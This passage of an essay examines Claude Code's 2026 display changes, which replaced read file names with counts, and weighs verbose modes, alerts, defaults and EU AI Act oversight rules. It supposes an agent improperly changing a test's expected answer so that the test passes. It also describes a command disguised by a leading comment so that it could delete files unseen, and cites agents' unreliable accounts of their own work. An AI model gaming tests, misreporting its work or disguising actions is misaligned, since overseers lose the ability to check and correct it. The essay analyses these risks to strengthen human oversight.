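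Anthropic restored the file paths by changing verbose mode, an optional setting for people who want more detail. The mode used to show much more than file names, including the model's reasoning and the full output of helper agents. Anthropic moved this extra detail behind the shortcut Ctrl+O, so users could now choose to see counts, paths or nearly everything.

Many people in the discussion did not realise that verbose mode had changed. They assumed it would still fill the screen with output and kept asking for a simple switch that added the names. One called it far too verbose before learning of the change. Cherny conceded that Anthropic probably should have renamed it. Another user suggested a temporary on-screen message explaining how to get the names back, which would also have reached people who never read forums.

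Since then, Anthropic has shortened more routine entries but made some unusual events easier to see. The following changes come from its *Changelog* and the later release notes.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the display |
|---|---|
| 17 February | While the agent is reading or searching, the current file or search pattern appears under the count |
| 14 March | Everyone sees a notice when Claude Code falls back to another model; before, only verbose mode showed it |
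| 20 March | Reads and searches through an outside service shrink to one line naming the service |
| 15 April | Ctrl+O switches only between the normal and detailed views, and the very short focus view gets its own command |
| 17 April | A command of several lines that begins with a comment appears in full |
| 30 October | Users can no longer approve an action from the list of recently blocked ones unless they can read all of it |
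| 3 November | A notice appears when the automated check has no answer about a helper agent's action |

The February change helps someone following a run but does little for an auditor, because the file name disappears when the agent moves on. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the page for an unofficial patch, explains that Claude Code already has the names but discards them when the line collapses. The patch keeps them, so the line becomes "Read 3 files" followed by the three names in brackets. The original complaint on GitHub had 184 reactions when the page was written.

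Users of Cursor, a rival programming tool, noticed something similar. In the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, one user says the filename appeared during the read and then vanished, leaving only the word "Read". Cursor's staff investigated it as a possible bug.

### What the names were for

The users' most specific argument was that seeing file names let them stop an agent early when it took a wrong turn. In the Hacker News discussion, a chief technology officer explained that several unrelated parts of a large company's code may contain files with "payment" in their names, so an agent can easily start in the wrong part. This user wanted to see the names in the first three seconds and then switch to another task. Another user watched the names to know when to interrupt and supply missing context, which avoided a long detour.

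File names can also matter for security. One retired engineer in the discussion would have wanted a separate monitor for access to critical folders. If the agent in the invented run had opened a file of customers' passwords, the developer would have seen only "Read 3 files" and had no reason to worry. The names also let an auditor skim a session and see what information the agent had when it made a decision.

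The strongest complaint came from a screen reader user who runs technology at an accessibility company. The new default gave this user too little information, and the old verbose mode, heard line by line, gave far too much. The file names had been a usable middle ground. Cherny recommended the revised verbose mode. Claude Code now also has a screen reader mode, and Anthropic's documentation says it keeps the older scrolling display in nearly all sessions.

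Cherny mainly argued that agents now work for much longer. When Claude Code first came out, it could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026, it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes days. Over runs that long, a full list of file reads would bury the edits and other tool calls that users need to see. Terminals make this worse because they have little space and only one font size, and some draw text slowly.

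Long runs are a problem, but they are not typical. In Anthropic's own data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns would not have flooded the screen. The program could also meet the chief technology officer's request by listing the first few files by name and switching to counts if the run grew long.

The unofficial patch is even simpler. It puts up to three names on the existing line, and for larger groups it shows the last name and the number of others. This adds few or no lines, so the length of modern runs doesn't justify removing the names from short groups. Slow terminals don't justify it either. Several commenters blamed Claude Code's own drawing software for the delays, and Cherny said Anthropic had recently rewritten it to be much more efficient.

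The users' case also has gaps. They gave examples of useful interruptions, but nobody measured how often seeing a file name led to one. File names also help users catch only one kind of error, an agent working in the wrong place. In the invented run, the agent opened the right files but made the wrong changes, so the file names at events 4 and 5 would have reassured the developer.

### What the silent majority wanted

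People who complain on GitHub are a self-selected group, and 184 reactions cannot show what share of users missed the names. But Anthropic also offered little evidence about other users. Cherny wrote that staff had used the new display for over a month before its release and that this had produced "an experience that most users preferred". Cherny gave no figures and did not explain how Anthropic had measured the preference.

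Staff who build an agent are unlikely to use it the way a new customer would. They know how it usually behaves and can ask a colleague when something looks odd. Some customers did want less detail. One in the Hacker News discussion asked to hide all code and see only plans, summaries, decisions and questions, but nobody knows how many others wanted the same.

Anthropic could test which display works better by randomly showing some new users names and others counts. It could then compare how soon each group interrupts a run that is going wrong and how much of the agent's work they later undo. Preference is a poor guide to performance, as Vessey and Galletta found with graphs and tables, so asking users which display they like would be easier but less useful.

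### Progressive disclosure and its rivals

Cherny described the new display as progressive disclosure, which means showing a summary first and the detail on request. This spares beginners from long output, but they may not know that more detail exists or when they need it. Experts know where to look but have to open the detail repeatedly, and one user complained of losing their place each time. In February, Ctrl+O showed extra detail for only the last four messages, and users had to press another shortcut to see the rest.

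People who never change a setting or press a key see only the summary, so it has to include the clue that would make someone look further. "Read 2 files" gives no reason for suspicion, but "Edited the test file" might, at least to a programmer.

Makers can also let users choose a level of detail in advance. *UI & Display*, a copy of Claude Code's settings guide, lists three starting views: default, verbose and focus. According to Anthropic, users have been able to turn on verbose mode with a single typed command since version 2.1.181.

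Some users wanted finer control, with separate switches for reasoning, files, commands and helper agents. Four switches would produce 16 displays for Anthropic to test and support, and Cherny wanted to avoid overly specific settings. Beginners would also have to choose settings before knowing which details matter. Experts benefit most from finer control, but they rely on each level continuing to show the same information, and what verbose mode showed had changed.

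The level of detail a user chooses can even affect what the agent writes. Since April, Claude has written fuller closing messages in the focus view because the user will see little else. This helps readers in a hurry but makes them more dependent on the agent's account of its own work, which Yang and colleagues found is often unreliable.

Another option is to keep the main display short and give experts a separate tool. After the dispute, a developer built claude-devtools, a free program that reads the session logs Claude Code already saves on the user's computer. According to Sawers, it shows each edit line by line, separates the work of helper agents, and breaks down how much text each file and tool result used. The developer wanted full detail without the noise of the old verbose mode.

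Such a tool doesn't make anything worse for beginners, but they probably never hear of it. Experts have to install it and keep a second window open, and updates may break it. The unofficial patch is especially fragile because it searches for particular words in Claude Code's program to decide where to insert the names.

A separate view may also receive less information than the main one. Claude Code users can follow a session from another device, such as a phone. Since version 2.1.251, according to Anthropic, this remote view has shown the tool calls of helper agents that run in the foreground. But helpers run in the background by default, and for those the remote view showed only their status.

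Alerts for exceptions interrupt users only when something unusual happens, so they reach even people who have never opened a settings menu. Several of Anthropic's later changes work this way, including the notices about fallback models and unanswered checks.

Deciding what counts as unusual is the hard part. Suppose an agent edits a test file in 20 of 100 runs, and two of those edits are improper. An alert for every such edit would catch both but raise 18 false alarms, and users would soon learn to dismiss it. A narrower rule could flag only changes to the expected result of a test that has just failed. This would catch event 9 with far fewer false alarms but miss an agent that deleted the test instead.

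Beginners gain the most from alerts, if the message explains the problem in words they understand. A shop owner would understand "The agent changed the correct answer in a test it was failing", but not the name of the test file. Experts who rely on alerts give up some control, because someone else has decided what deserves their attention. They still need the full record to find faults that the alert rules don't cover.

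The best default is probably a short display that names the files, with alerts for a few well-chosen exceptions and the full record one keypress away. Nobody has tested this combination against the alternatives.

A simple display can leave out details, but it must not let an agent disguise an action. Before the change of 17 April, Claude Code's transcript did not always show all of a command that began with a comment, a note that the computer ignores. A command could start with a comment such as "list the files" and then delete them, so even a careful reader of the short version could have been misled. Anthropic described the change as closing a way to spoof the display.

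### What a default decides

A default matters because many people keep it. Suppose 100 of a product's 1,000 users need file names and the other 900 prefer counts. Experts are more likely to look for settings, so say 60 percent of those who need names and 10 percent of the others would find the switch. If counts are the default, 40 people are left without the display that suits them, compared with 810 if names are the default.

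With these invented figures, Anthropic's choice is better unless lacking names is about 20 times as harmful as having too many. That is possible, since scrolling past clutter takes a few seconds, while an agent working in the wrong part of the code can waste an hour. The calculation also depends on people knowing what they need, and a beginner who prefers counts may be someone who would have benefited from seeing the names. Putting names on the existing line avoids most of this trade-off.

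A few weeks later, on 4 March, Anthropic changed another default, reducing Claude Code's reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers. Anthropic explained how to change the setting in the release notes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users complained that the program seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

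Any user who knew about the setting could have gone back to high on the first day. Anthropic still had to change the default, so the option was evidently not enough. The episode is also a reason to be cautious about the internal testing behind the file-name change. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces that spring's complaints to three changes, including this one. Another was an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, to make the model less wordy. The Decoder reports that wider tests later found a 3 percent drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Shortening the display is therefore safer than telling the agent to write less, which removes text from the record and may make the work worse. With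 a short display, the full record is still available to anyone who wants it.

Hiding detail also makes it harder for users to work out why a product has got worse. Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions and linked Claude Code's decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning. In TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, Cherny responds that the change affected only the display, not the amount of reasoning. That may be right, but users who couldn't see the reasoning couldn't check.

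In May, Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report from workshops in London, where some developers felt pushed out of the programming process and pointed to the missing reasoning text. That text was limited evidence of what the model was doing, but losing it and the file names within weeks left users with less information about the model's work.

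### Requiring visibility by law

Feng and colleagues argue that regulators should require some of the interface features they found in 22 agent systems. Many of these features make a product easier to use, so makers already have good reasons to offer them. But a maker can later remove them for convenience, under market pressure, or because of an A/B test, which compares results from two groups of users given different versions. For example, a maker might replace file names with counts because users in a test completed more tasks, even if they also missed more errors, which the test didn't measure.

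Governments already regulate some interfaces. Several countries require marketing e-mails to include an easy way to unsubscribe, and European and American laws require many services to be accessible to people with disabilities. Privacy laws also require companies to offer certain controls over personal data. Checking whether an agent's display shows enough is much harder than checking whether an unsubscribe button works.

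Feng and colleagues would start with the features that makers have the least reason to provide, such as a sign that an agent's sealed-off environment is still secure. They give visible reasoning a lower priority because many developers already show it voluntarily. Claude Code's history weakens that ranking because Anthropic cut back both the file names and the reasoning text early in 2026, after showing them voluntarily.

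A legal requirement could easily be too vague or too specific, though. If the law required a step-by-step trace, "Read 3 files" might count as a step, even though it doesn't name the files. If it required every file name to appear by default, a run with 4,000 reads would display 4,000 names. That rule would also mean little for an agent that books hotels.

A more workable minimum requirement would be a complete record that the user can open in one step. Claude Code would probably have met most of this requirement even after the change, so the requirement would not have kept file names on the main screen. But it would stop makers from discarding the record or burying it in a menu. Feng and colleagues similarly propose that regulators could set rules on how many clicks it takes to reach the controls for an agent's memory of its user.

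Regulators could also test what people can do with a display. An evaluator might check whether users can find which files the agent changed in a finished run, or stop a run in progress before the agent sends an e-mail. Such tests would leave designers free to choose the layout. Feng and colleagues recommend preparing outside evaluators for such work and measuring the effects on users, in case a rule backfires. The tests would have to include people who keep the default settings, because otherwise a maker could pass by offering an expert view that few people open.

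No display can make people pay attention. Feng and colleagues compare agents with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel even though they might be thinking about something else. Most testers in Anthropic's planted-command study also approved a dangerous command shown on their screen. A law requiring someone to watch every run could therefore add hours of work and a false sense of safety. Requirements that an agent's actions be shown, recorded and stoppable are easier to justify because they help people who do pay attention.

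The EU's AI Act already has a general rule of this kind for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including through suitable interface tools. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to reject or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it.

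Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This check is a stronger safeguard than a warning, though the second person may simply agree with the first.

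Article 14 does not prescribe a timeline, a list of files or a particular default. If a company uses an agent to rank 43 job applicants and the display reads "Read 40 applications", a careful recruiter would see that three were missing but would need the names to know which ones. Under Article 14, the question would be whether the recruiter could notice and correct such a failure, which depends on the whole system as well as the wording of that line. An ordinary programming agent like the one in the invented run would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

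These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.
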